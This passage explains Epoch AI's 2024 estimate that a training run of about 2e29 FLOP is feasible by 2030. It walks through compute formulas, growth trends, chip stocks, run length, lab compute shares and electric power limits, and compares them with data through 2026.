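# Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of the largest AI training run feasible by 2030

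## The question the report asked and the quantities it uses

AI developers produce a model in a training run, a long computation in which thousands of chips process a large body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. The amount of computation in the largest runs has grown roughly fourfold a year. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) asks whether it is technically possible for that growth to continue until the end of the decade. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, published the report on 20 August 2024. The report concludes that a run of about 2e29 FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and 2e29 is a 2 followed by 29 zeros.

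Fourfold a year is faster than the peak growth Epoch AI reports for mobile phone adoption (twofold a year, 1980 to 1987), human genome sequencing (3.3-fold, 2008 to 2015) and installed solar capacity (1.5-fold, 2001 to 2010). Epoch AI examined four things that could plausibly limit growth at that pace: electric power, the number of advanced chips that factories can make, the amount of data in the world, and the delays that build up inside a computing cluster when steps have to happen one after another. For each, it estimated the largest run that would be possible in 2030. A run counts as feasible if projected supplies would allow a single developer to carry it out, whether or not any developer will choose to pay for it.

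The size of training runs gets this much attention because bigger runs have tended to produce better models. In a separate analysis of training trends, Epoch AI attributed about two thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models to scale. Epoch AI is more cautious in a footnote to the 2024 report, where it writes that scale probably explains most of the gains from pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Scale's share is less clear when the later stages of refinement are included.

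### Operations, parameters and tokens

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of numbers with fractions. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which is easy to confuse with FLOP. The total includes only the run that produces the model, not earlier experiments or the work of answering users afterwards.

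Two quantities mostly determine how many operations a run needs. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Tokens are the units in which the model reads its data, each about three quarters of an English word. The first of the report's two formulas joins them:

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training also needs a backward pass through the model to work out how each parameter should change, and that takes about four more.

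Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), on 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters. Six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens is 3.8e25 FLOP, which matches the figure Meta published.

The second formula settles how a developer should split a budget. The same number of operations can pay for a bigger model that reads less or a smaller one that reads more. Earlier work by Kaplan and colleagues had favored size: with ten times the compute, make the model 5.5 times bigger and the dataset only 1.8 times bigger. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and found that the two should grow in roughly equal proportion. They then tested the finding on a large model. Chinchilla, with 70 billion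 parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, used the same compute as the older Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a collection of exam-like questions, against Gopher's 60.0%. Its ratio of data to size became the Chinchilla rule:

tokens = 20 × parameters

The best ratio of training tokens to parameters can be the same for models of very different sizes. Hoffmann and colleagues described a model's prediction error as *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. The first term is error that no model can remove, the second shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. The budget fixes *N* × *D*, so the error is lowest when a small shift between *N* and *D* no longer reduces it. If the two exponents are equal, the ratio of *D* to *N* at that point is always *B*/*A* raised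 to the power 1/α. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives an exponent of about 0.35 and a *B* about 2.85 times *A*, which produce the familiar ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter.

Together, the two formulas imply that compute equals 120 times the square of the parameter count, or 0.3 times the square of the token count. A run with 100 times the compute therefore needs only ten times as much data. A run of 2e29 FLOP would train a model of about 41 trillion parameters on about 820 trillion tokens, more than fifty times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

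The first formula is little more than a count of operations for models that use all their parameters on every token. The second is an empirical fit, and applying it at 2e29 FLOP is a large extrapolation, since that run would be about 350,000 times larger than Chinchilla's. Some evidence also suggests that the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes with scale. Based on its own fitting experiments, Meta's team estimated that the best use of 3.8e25 FLOP would be to train a model with 402 billion parameters on 16.55 trillion tokens. That is about 41 tokens per parameter, twice the Chinchilla figure. Extrapolating Meta's fit to 2e29 FLOP gives roughly 1,500 trillion tokens, nearly double the number given by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. However, Meta's team also found that the optimum gets flatter as compute budgets grow, so a small deviation from the best ratio has little effect on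 performance.

Developers also depart from the recommended ratio of data to model size on purpose. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives both formulas as the standard rules of thumb, but it also describes the now common practice of training a small model on far more data than the rule recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run. In the 2024 estimate, the choice of ratio mainly affects the limits set by data and by delays. It hardly affects the power and chip limits, because power and chip supply restrict the number of operations more or less directly.

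### Where the trend leads

The report's central number began as an extrapolation. Epoch AI took Llama 3.1 405B as the starting point in 2024 and multiplied by 4.1 for each of six years:

3.8e25 × 4.1⁶ = 3.8e25 × 4,750 ≈ 2e29 FLOP

The on-trend size is about 2e29 FLOP, which the largest training runs would reach in 2030 if they kept growing at their past rate. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2e25 FLOP, so the 2030 run would be about 10,000 times larger. GPT-4 was in turn about 10,000 times larger than GPT-2, which took about 2e21 FLOP in 2019. Epoch AI used this comparison to illustrate the scale of the increase, because GPT-2 wrote rudimentary text and GPT-4 could solve fairly sophisticated problems. The GPT-4 figure is an estimate based on the chips and time used to train it, and Epoch AI labels it low-precision in its list of the largest models.

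Small changes in the annual growth rate make a large difference after six years of compounding. The report's footnote describes 4.1 as the growth rate for frontier models, the largest of their time. In its trend analysis, Epoch AI had fitted that rate to a broader group of "notable" models, which are highly cited, record-setting, historically important or widely used. The data ran from 2010 to May 2024, and the 90% interval was 3.7 to 4.6. For models among the ten largest at release, the rate was 5.3 over the whole period and 4.2 after 2018. The 4.2 figure excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that were very large for their time; including them lowers it to 3.3.

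The analysis recommended "4-5x/year" as a summary of the growth in training compute. From the same starting point, training compute would reach 5e28 FLOP in 2030 if it grew 3.3x per year, or 6e29 if it grew 5x per year. So 2e29 is a reasonable middle value, accurate to within a factor of three or four.

Later data are closer to the faster end of the range. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of running estimates updated on 5 November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run with a public estimate is Grok 4's, at about 5e26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and the 2024 trend line gives only 1.6e26 FLOP for that date. Extrapolating from Grok 4 at the same rate of 4.1x a year gives an on-trend size of about 6e29 FLOP for mid-2030.

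The trend describes the largest runs, though, which do not always produce the best models. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimates that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. New methods in the later stages of training had made it possible to get better results from a smaller run. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, while the largest runs kept growing about fivefold a year.

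### From chips to operations

Two of the four limits start from physical supplies, and converting a stock of chips into FLOP takes one more calculation. Developers own many kinds of chip, so Epoch AI expressed them all in H100-equivalents. The H100, an Nvidia processor, was the standard chip for large training runs in 2024. A mixed stock's size in H100-equivalents is the number of H100s that would match its combined speed, so a newer chip that is four times as fast counts as four.

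An H100 can perform at most about 1e15 FLOP/s when it stores each number in 16 bits, and about 2e15 when it uses 8 bits, which rounds numbers more coarsely. Epoch AI compared stocks of chips at 16-bit speed, but it expected developers to train in 8 bits by 2030, so it used the higher figure in its projections. No run gets the full speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. The share of the full speed that a run achieves is its utilization. The report assumes about 40%, which is realistic given that Meta reached 38% to 43% with Llama 3.1 405B.

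The number of operations is then chips × peak speed × utilization × time. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so for 16 million H100-equivalents:

16 million × 2e15 FLOP/s × 0.40 × 15.8 million s ≈ 2e29 FLOP

The method also closely estimates the compute used in a past training run. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 H100s for 72 days in 16-bit precision. At 40% utilization, this gives 4e25 FLOP, close to the published 3.8e25.

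Lowering one factor means raising another. A three-month run, for example, would need about twice as many chips (30 million in the report). As of late 2026, the largest data center that Epoch AI knows of, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, less than a tenth of the 16 million in the example.

### The four limits

The figure of 2e29 FLOP is the training compute that the trend would reach by 2030 if supplies were ignored. It is also the report's estimate of what supplies would allow, which is based on the four limits.

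Epoch AI gave each limit as an 80% interval, a range it thinks has an 80% chance of containing the true value. The intervals came from a simulation over uncertain inputs, many of which were Epoch AI's own informed guesses. The table shows each interval beside the on-trend size of 2e29. The intervals for power, chips and data begin below that size, so Epoch AI saw a real chance that any one of these would stop the trend before 2030. The interval for delays begins at fifteen times the on-trend size.

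| Limit | What is scarce | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | Compared with 2e29 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power | Electricity that one developer can gather for a run | 2e28 to 2e30 | 0.1 to 10 times |
| Chips | H100-equivalents that one developer can put into a run | 1e29 to 5e30 | 0.5 to 25 times |
| Data | Usable text, images and video | 6e28 to 2e32 | 0.3 to 1,000 times |
| Latency | Time for steps that must happen one after another | 3e30 to 1e32 | 15 to 500 times |

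## How long a run lasts and how much of the supply one company can use

The power limit and the chip limit both depend on how long the run lasts and what share of the supply a single company can put into it. Epoch AI put the duration at 2 to 9 months and the share at 16% to 40%, with a best guess of 26%. The size of the run is proportional to both, so going from the low end of both ranges to the high end makes it about eleven times larger with the same supply of power and chips.

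### Why developers do not train for longer

A developer short of chips could train for longer. With 16 million H100-equivalents, a six-month run would reach 2e29 FLOP and a two-year run would reach 8e29. But chips and algorithms improve in the meantime, so a rival who starts later can finish on the same day with a better model.

Suppose this progress makes each dollar of computing four times as productive every year, and several developers with equal budgets want to finish on the same date. A developer who starts 12 months before that date beats one who starts 24 months before, because the run is half as long but its computing is four times as productive. Starting 6 months before only ties with starting 12 months before, because the run is half as long and its computing is twice as productive. Starting 3 months before loses to starting 6 months before, so the best length is between 6 and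 12 months.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, gave the general form of this argument. A developer buys chips at time *S* and runs them until a deadline *T*, and the computing power that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate *g*. The total computation is then proportional to

e^(*gS*) × (*T* − *S*)

Delaying the start raises the first factor at a rate of *g* a year and shrinks the second at a rate of 1/(*T* − *S*). The gain and the loss cancel when *T* − *S* = 1/*g*, which is the best length for the run. This length depends only on the rate of improvement, not on the size of the budget.

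The answer varies a great deal with what the developer gains by waiting:

| What improves while the developer waits | Growth rate *g* per year | Best length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, budgets and algorithms | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

Budgets matter because a developer who waits has more money to spend. That incentive disappears if the developer can add new chips during the run as the money comes in, and the best length with chips and budgets alone then goes back to 3.6 years. The developer still has a reason to wait for better algorithms, because it more or less fixes the training recipe at the start. In May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added a case with all three kinds of progress and chips added during the run, and found a best length of 10.2 months. Their headline conclusion,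 that runs will probably last less than 14 to 15 months, comes from the case with chips and algorithms.

Sevilla and colleagues argued that the formula applies even if developers rarely work to a fixed deadline, because many labs start runs at different times, and the largest model in any given quarter will come from whichever lab happened to start closest to the optimal time. They also expected real runs to be shorter than the formula suggests, because progress is uncertain and long runs are hard to keep going. Meta's engineers, training an earlier model called OPT on 128 servers, could not go more than a day or two without a failure that needed manual repair.

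Renting is a more serious exception. A developer who rents a small fraction of a cloud provider's chips should wait as long as possible and then train briefly on a very large number of them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, but they take up so much of the market that the exception probably doesn't apply well to them.

The formula gives a soft limit because the total changes slowly near the best length. A run half that long still achieves 82% of the maximum, and one twice that long achieves 74%. Better algorithms make each operation count for more but do not add operations, so a developer who cared only about the number of FLOP would consider chip progress alone and train for more than three years. The nine-month ceiling is therefore a judgment about what a sensible developer would want, which adds a small element of choice to an estimate that is otherwise about supply.

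### How long runs have lasted

In 2024 Epoch AI found that training runs of notable models had lengthened by about 20% a year since 2010, which would make them three times as long by 2030. Llama 3.1 405B took 72 days, so the trend implied runs of about seven months. Epoch AI expected runs to stay under six months if chips and algorithms kept improving at their current pace, and to approach nine months only if progress stalled. For this reason, the simulation behind its ranges links slower chip progress to longer runs. However, one of its examples exceeds the nine-month limit, with a 5 GW campus needing more than 300 days to reach 2e29 FLOP. In 100 days, the same campus would reach about 7e28 FLOP.

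In a July 2025 update, Epoch AI estimated from 38 large language models released since 2020 that training time at the frontier was growing faster, at 1.4-fold a year (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5). It also recalculated the best length for a run, using newer estimates that algorithms were improving threefold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.35-fold. The result was 8.6 months (90% interval 6.1 to 14.2). If both trends held, frontier runs would reach that length around May 2027 (interval August 2025 to September 2029). Longer runs had supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so once runs stopped getting longer, developers would have to add chips faster or accept slower growth.

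Runs may have stopped lengthening well before that point. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, recent accounts suggested that frontier training had settled at around two months, the bottom of the 2024 range. A two-month run of 2e29 FLOP needs about 48 million H100-equivalents, three times as many as a six-month run. Six months is still a reasonable value for a feasible run, though it looks too long as a guide to what developers will do. Nothing physical prevents a run of that length, and the 2025 formula suggests that stopping at two months gives up about half of the achievable total.

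### The share one company can command

For the second input, Epoch AI asked which company had the most AI chips at the start of 2024 and what fraction of the world's stock it held. Companies publish little about their chip holdings, so the estimates in Epoch AI's Appendix B combine analysts' reports, announced plans and sales revenue.

| Owner | H100-equivalents at the start of 2024 | Main evidence |
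| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 400,000 to 1.4 million | Analysts' estimates of shipments of TPUs, Google's own AI chips |
| Microsoft | 150,000 to 600,000 | 150,000 H100s bought by the end of 2023, older chips, reported plans to triple its stock |
| Meta | 150,000 to 600,000 | 150,000 H100s bought by the end of 2023, a target of 600,000 H100-equivalents for the end of 2024 |
| Amazon | Probably no more than Google | 50,000 H100s and an unknown number of its own Trainium chips |
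| World | 1.5 to 3.5 million | Sales of H100s and older processors, plus Google's TPUs |

Google had the largest stock, which was among the hardest to count. The analyst firm TechInsights estimated shipments of 1.5 million TPUs in 2022 and 2 million in 2023. Most were probably fifth-generation TPUs, which come in an efficient version and a much faster one. Epoch AI did not know the mix, so it allowed for a share of 10% to 90% for the faster version.

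Its best guess was that Google held 33% of the world's stock, with a range of 20% to 50%. The table's figures are consistent with this: the geometric midpoints of the two ranges are about 750,000 and 2.3 million, and the first is 33% of the second. Epoch AI then assumed that a company would use 80% of its chips for training:

33% × 80% ≈ 26%

Multiplying 20% and 50% by the same 80% gives 16% and 40%, so the range reflects uncertainty about Google's stock but not about the 80%.

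The share of the supply one company can use is 10% to 40% in the summary of the 2024 report, but 16% to 40% in a footnote and Appendix B. The 10% figure also appears in the discussion of chips, where 10% to 40% is the share that one lab *owns*, before any deduction for inference (running finished models for users). Epoch AI says its model follows Appendix B, so the results probably use 16%. Using 10% instead would lower the bottom of the range by a factor of 1.6.

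Epoch AI also applied this share to electric power, because it had better data on chips than on power and the two tend to be correlated. But the chip stocks are worldwide and the power estimate covers only the United States, so this step works if Google's share of American AI data centers is about the same as its share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI did not check this separately.

### Where the 80% comes from

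Epoch AI starts from the argument that a lab should devote similar amounts of computation to training and inference. A better-trained model needs less computation per answer to reach a given quality, so a lab can trade one for the other. In Epoch AI's example, a lab that uses 1 unit of computation for training and 100 for inference could get the same results with 10 units of each, cutting the total from 101 units to 20.

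If serving a model takes as much compute as training it, and training compute grows fourfold a year, a lab will use 80% of its compute for training. The share is above 50% because the models it serves were trained a year earlier, with less compute. In 2030, for example, the lab will be serving its 2029 models. If training those took one unit of compute, serving them also takes one unit, while training the 2030 models takes four of the five units the lab uses in total.

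Epoch AI's wording is slightly off. It describes one quarter of total compute going to inference and three quarters to training, but then concludes that training gets 80%. The 80% matches its example, in which training uses four of the five units of compute. Using 75% instead would lower the final share only from 26% to 25%.

The assumed one-year delay matters more. If a lab's users were running models trained only six months earlier, training compute would have doubled in the meantime, so training would get 67% of the lab's chips and the largest run would get about 22% of the world's. With no delay, training would get half the lab's chips, and the largest run's share of the world's chips would fall to between 16% and 17%, the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

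Labs have given inference far more than a fifth of their compute. In the reported allocations that Epoch AI collected in 2025, inference took 60% to 80%. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and R&D, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported in June 2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be rising much faster than the capacity to produce them.

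Only a minority of the research half goes to the runs that produce finished models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share at three companies. At OpenAI in 2024 it was 9.6%, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. It was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest of the money went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of actual operations than of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

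A run's share of a year's spending also understates the share of the company's chips it uses while it is going. If half of OpenAI's compute went to research and development, and a tenth of that to final runs, then final runs used 5% of the year's total. If all of that went to a single two-month run, the run would have used about 30% of the company's chips while it lasted. The inputs come from different years, so this figure is rough, but it is well below 80%.

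### The share that labs use today

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied labs together probably used less than half. Google owned the most, about a quarter of the world total. Google DeepMind, the division that trains its leading models, probably had access to slightly under half of that. About half of Google's AI computing goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies using Google's own models.

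Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates for the five labs, in H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. The order at the top is uncertain, because the 90% interval for DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million. These numbers are not exactly comparable with those for 2024, because Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) counts chips by their 8-bit speed where they have one, while Appendix B used 16-bit speed. The choice changes the count for Amazon's Trainium2 by a factor of two.

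Repeating the Appendix B calculation with Google's newer share gives 25% × 80% = 20%, close to the original result. Starting instead from what the best-supplied lab actually uses gives only 8% to 12%. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single frontier run uses about 2.5% of installed capacity while it is under way, about a tenth of the 26% in the 2024 estimate.

The 2.5% is compatible with the 26% because the first reflects how labs choose to use their chips, and the second how much of the supply one company could put into a single run. Labs use most of their chips for experiments and paying customers, but they could move many of those chips to one large run. Epoch AI assumed that a company would do this for a limited time and later use the same cluster for inference. A lab can also rent more chips, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it agreed to take over all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center,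 with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The gap between the two figures also leaves room for runs to grow faster than the chip supply, although labs may choose not to use it.

Google's cloud business provides some evidence against the estimate, because Google cannot redirect chips promised to outside customers to a training run. If half of Google's quarter of the world's stock is committed this way, 80% of the remainder is 10% of the world's stock. Based on the supply at the end of 2025, assuming a share much above 10% for any single developer would then be unreasonable, and both the power and the chip limits would shrink by a factor of about 2.6.

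The estimate is for 2030, however, and the leading labs' shares are rising. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. If that difference persisted, OpenAI alone would reach 33%, Appendix B's figure for Google, between late 2028 and early 2030. Epoch AI warns that a couple of years of data cannot establish such a trend.

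## The limit set by electric power

Epoch AI expected electric power to stop the growth of training runs before any other limit did. A data center's power capacity, the largest electrical load it can carry, determines how many chips can run there at once. It is usually measured in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts, and gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. A large nuclear reactor produces about 1 GW.

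To find the limit, Epoch AI estimated how much power a training run of 2e29 FLOP would need in 2030 and how much one developer could obtain in the United States by then. Some other countries may have more room to expand their power supply. Chinese power companies, for example, installed over 1,000 GW of capacity in the decade before the estimate.

### How much power the on-trend run needs

Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts. The rest of the server and the network roughly double that, and cooling and power distribution add another 20%:

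700 W × 1.96 × 1.2 ≈ 1,700 W

At that rate, Meta's 16,000 H100s needed about 27 MW to train Llama 3.1 405B, as much as 23,000 American households use on average. Later measurements collected in Epoch AI's *AI energy use* support the 2024 estimate of overheads. Chips account for about 40% of the power in an AI data center, so a facility needs about 2.5 times what its chips draw, close to the 2.4 times implied by the 2024 figures.

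A run of 2e29 FLOP is about 5,000 times larger than Meta's, but its power demand grows much less than that. Chips used for AI had become 1.28 times as energy-efficient each year since 2010, which adds up to about fourfold over six years. Training in 8 bits instead of 16 would double the work done per watt. Finally, Epoch AI counted on the threefold lengthening of runs, which spreads the same energy over more days. Together:

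4 × 2 × 3 = 24

5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 200

200 × 27 MW ≈ 5.4 GW

With less rounding along the way, the result is 6 GW, which is the figure Epoch AI gives.

Six gigawatts is a small share of the national power supply. American power plants had a total capacity of about 1,200 GW in 2024 and produced 477 GW on average in 2023. But 6 GW is nearly a third of the roughly 20 GW that all American data centers drew on average, and several times more than any ordinary industrial site uses. Large aluminum smelters, among the most power-intensive factories, need about 1 GW.

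The efficiency assumption has held up well. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, reports efficiency gains of 26% a year across 47 chips and 40% a year across nine of the most widely used. Nvidia's B200 is about 62% more efficient than the H100, which it succeeded after two years, a gain of about 27% a year. If the leading chips kept improving at 40% a year, the six-year gain would be 7.5-fold instead of fourfold, and the run would need about 3 GW. The gain from 8-bit training is less certain. The chips' specifications indicate a doubling, but EPRI cautions that lower-precision numbers may lead to worse training or lower utilization.

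The longer duration is the weakest of the three assumptions. A 2e29 FLOP run lasting around two months would use as much energy as one lasting seven months, but it would need about 20 GW of power. The 6 GW estimate therefore depends on a developer being willing to train for seven months.

EPRI forecast in August 2025 that the largest training run would draw 4 to 16 GW in 2030. It assumed that each year training compute would grow 4.2-fold, efficiency would improve by 33% to 52%, and runs would get 10% to 20% longer. Under those assumptions, power demand grows about 2.6-fold a year (range 2.2 to 2.9). The forecast is mostly higher than 6 GW, partly because it starts from a higher level of power demand. xAI had trained Grok 3 in a data center with a peak capacity of around 150 MW, more than five times what Meta had needed for Llama 3.1 405B.

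The EPRI range describes demand, so it is comparable to the 6 GW figure, not to the amount of power that Epoch AI thought a developer could obtain. EPRI did not model power supply in detail. In its summary of the forecast, Epoch AI wrote that growth on this scale might not be feasible by 2030, especially at the upper end.

### How much power one site can supply

The simplest arrangement is a single campus powered by a neighboring plant or the grid. In Pennsylvania, Amazon owned a campus with a contract for up to 960 MW from the 2.5 GW nuclear plant next door. The 960 MW is 35 times the power Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Two utilities were trying to limit Amazon to the 300 MW it was already buying, arguing that the arrangement let it avoid its share of grid costs.

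Epoch AI thought it would be difficult to go much further this way. The United States had at least 27 power plants larger than 2.5 GW, the largest being the 6.8 GW Grand Coulee Dam, but much of their output was already committed under long-term contracts. Epoch AI found only two American plants over 3 GW built since 2000. One of them, a gas plant in Florida, took from March 2006 to July 2011 to go from permit to completion.

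Epoch AI based its estimate of the grid power available to a single training site on Northern Virginia, which has the largest concentration of data centers in the United States. The region's nearly 300 data centers had a combined capacity of about 5 GW in 2024. Dominion, the main local utility, expected the load from data centers to grow about 10% a year, which would bring the region to around 10 GW by 2030. Epoch AI treated 10 GW as a ceiling for training in one place because one campus was unlikely to get more power than an entire region of data centers.

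Epoch AI's actual estimate was lower, at 1 to 5 GW, although one passage of the report gives 2 to 5 GW. The estimate relied on what people in the industry were saying. The chief executive of NextEra, the largest American utility company, had said that sites for 1 GW data centers existed but that finding one for 5 GW would be challenging. Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly discussing a campus called Stargate that might need 5 GW by 2030.

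Power converts into FLOP in much the same way as a number of chips does:

run size = power × FLOP/s per watt × utilization × time

An H100 performs about 1.2e12 FLOP/s per watt at 8-bit precision, with overheads included, and a fourfold efficiency gain by 2030 would raise that to 4.7e12. At 40% utilization, 1 GW for two months would then give 1e28 FLOP, and 5 GW for nine months would give a little over 2e29. Epoch AI's simulation gave a range of 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP, so a single campus could power a run that keeps to the growth trend, about 2e29 FLOP, only if it had close to 5 GW and the run was long.

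Developers reached the bottom of the 1 to 5 GW range about four years early. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 MW for its computing hardware in November 2026. Colossus 2, which has the most computing power, is second at 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene is third at 824 MW. These figures exclude cooling, whereas the 1,700 W per chip includes it. Adding 20% for cooling, Epoch AI's default for companies like Amazon, brings New Carlisle to about 1.2 GW. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

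The top of the range is harder to judge. The largest site on Epoch AI's list of planned data centers is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 MW of computing load in the second quarter of 2028, or about 2.7 GW with cooling. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and at that pace it would be around 3.6 GW of computing load by then. Known projects therefore imply that growth will slow to a doubling about every 16 months. This apparent slowdown may be due to the list including only sites where construction has begun. Even at the slower pace, the largest campus would pass 5 GW during 2029.

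In April 2026 the Stargate project had seven American sites, which Epoch AI projected would together exceed 9 GW by 2029. The power that OpenAI was reportedly seeking in one place in 2024 is therefore expected, but at several locations hundreds of kilometers apart.

### How much power many sites can supply

A developer that can train across several sites is not limited to the power one utility can deliver. To estimate how much power such a developer could use, Epoch AI started with the total capacity of US data centers. These data centers drew a little over 20 GW on average, and data centers typically use 40% to 60% of their capacity, so their total capacity was between 33 and 50 GW. Epoch AI used 40 GW as its estimate. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks individual data centers, had similar figures for North America, with 36 GW at the end of 2023 and a projected 48 GW at the end of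 2024.

Epoch AI collected growth forecasts. Dominion was planning for 10% to 15% a year and another Virginia utility for 17%. Goldman Sachs expected 15%, as did EPRI in a scenario with rapid adoption of AI. Growth had been faster between 2019 and 2023, at about 20% a year. Epoch AI considered 10% to 30% achievable and chose 15% as its central value.

Most data centers in 2024 did other work, such as running websites and storing files. AI used only about 3 GW of the 40. Forecasts for the other 37 GW had it growing at 8% to 11% a year, and Epoch AI took the lower figure. The power left for AI in 2030 is then:

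All data centers: 40 GW × 1.15⁶ ≈ 90 GW

Other uses: 37 GW × 1.08⁶ ≈ 60 GW

AI: 90 GW − 60 GW = 30 GW

One company's largest run could use 26% of that, or about 8 GW, which is a little more than the 6 GW the on-trend run needs. Over six months, 8 GW would give about 2.4e29 FLOP. After allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, Epoch AI gave a range of 2 to 45 GW, or 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP.

The range is wide largely because the 30 GW is a difference between two much larger numbers. A modest change in either one has a large effect on what remains:

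| Growth of all data centers per year | Total in 2030 | Left for AI if other uses grow 8% | Left for AI if other uses grow 11% | One run's share in the 8% case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 71 GW | 12 GW | 2 GW | 3 GW |
| 15% | 93 GW | 34 GW | 23 GW | 9 GW |
| 20% | 119 GW | 61 GW | 50 GW | 16 GW |
| 30% | 193 GW | 134 GW | 124 GW | 35 GW |

Lowering total growth from 15% to 10% cuts total capacity by about a quarter, but it cuts the power left for AI by almost two thirds. With 10% growth overall and 11% growth in other uses, AI would have less power in 2030 than it had in 2024. An error in the starting capacity matters less, because it mostly affects both the total and the amount subtracted for other uses. Starting from 33 GW leaves 29 GW for AI, and starting from 50 GW leaves 41 GW.

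The subtraction gives other uses all the power they are forecast to need and leaves AI with the remainder. Epoch AI pointed out that a cloud company that earned more from AI could instead supply AI first. The forecasts of 10% to 17% growth also predicted how much power data centers would use, which depended partly on how much AI the forecasters expected. Epoch AI acknowledged that treating these forecasts as a limit on what utilities could deliver makes its estimate conservative.

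Growth since then has been closer to the lower rows of the table. S&P Global (2026) reports that grid power supplied to American data centers rose 25% in 2025, to about 64 GW. It forecasts 183 GW for 2030, up from the 117 GW it forecast ten months earlier. These figures include cryptocurrency mining, so they are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's 40 and 90 GW. But if other uses still took 60 GW of the 183 GW, AI would have about 120 GW, four times the 2024 estimate.

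The revision is smaller when measured by energy use. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) estimates that data centers could use 11.8% of American electricity by 2030, with scenarios from 9.5% to 15.3%. They now use about 4.5%, according to *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026). An 11.8% share of the electricity the country generated in 2023 is an average draw of 56 GW. The 90 GW of capacity in the 2024 estimate would draw 45 GW when used at about half its rating.

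AI's part of the total has grown much faster than the 2024 estimate required. Growing from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to 30 GW in 2030 takes an increase of 47% a year, which would have meant about 6.5 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts worldwide AI capacity at about 30 GW by that date. It doesn't give a figure for the United States, but EPRI assumed that half of the world's AI capacity was American and cited a dataset of large AI clusters in which the American share was 75%. Those shares suggest 15 to 22 GW in the United States, two to three times that 6.5 GW. EPRI's baseline for 2025, 10 GW worldwide and 5 GW in the United States, now looks too low.

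Newer projections of American AI capacity in 2030 have risen accordingly. EPRI estimated that it could exceed 50 GW, and Ostrovsky (2026) writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that it could reach 100 GW if trends continue. A company using 26% of 100 GW for a single run would have 26 GW, enough to reach 2e29 FLOP in under two months. A 10% share, closer to what the best-supplied lab uses today, would provide 10 GW, enough to reach the same total in about four months. On these projections, the growth in supply more than offsets a possible overestimate in the 26% share.

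### Whether distant sites can train one model

A single run can use all of this power only if chips in different places can train the same model. The chips update the model once for each large batch of data. Several data centers can each keep a copy of the model and process part of each batch, but they must combine their proposed changes to the parameters, known as gradients, before any of them can start the next batch.

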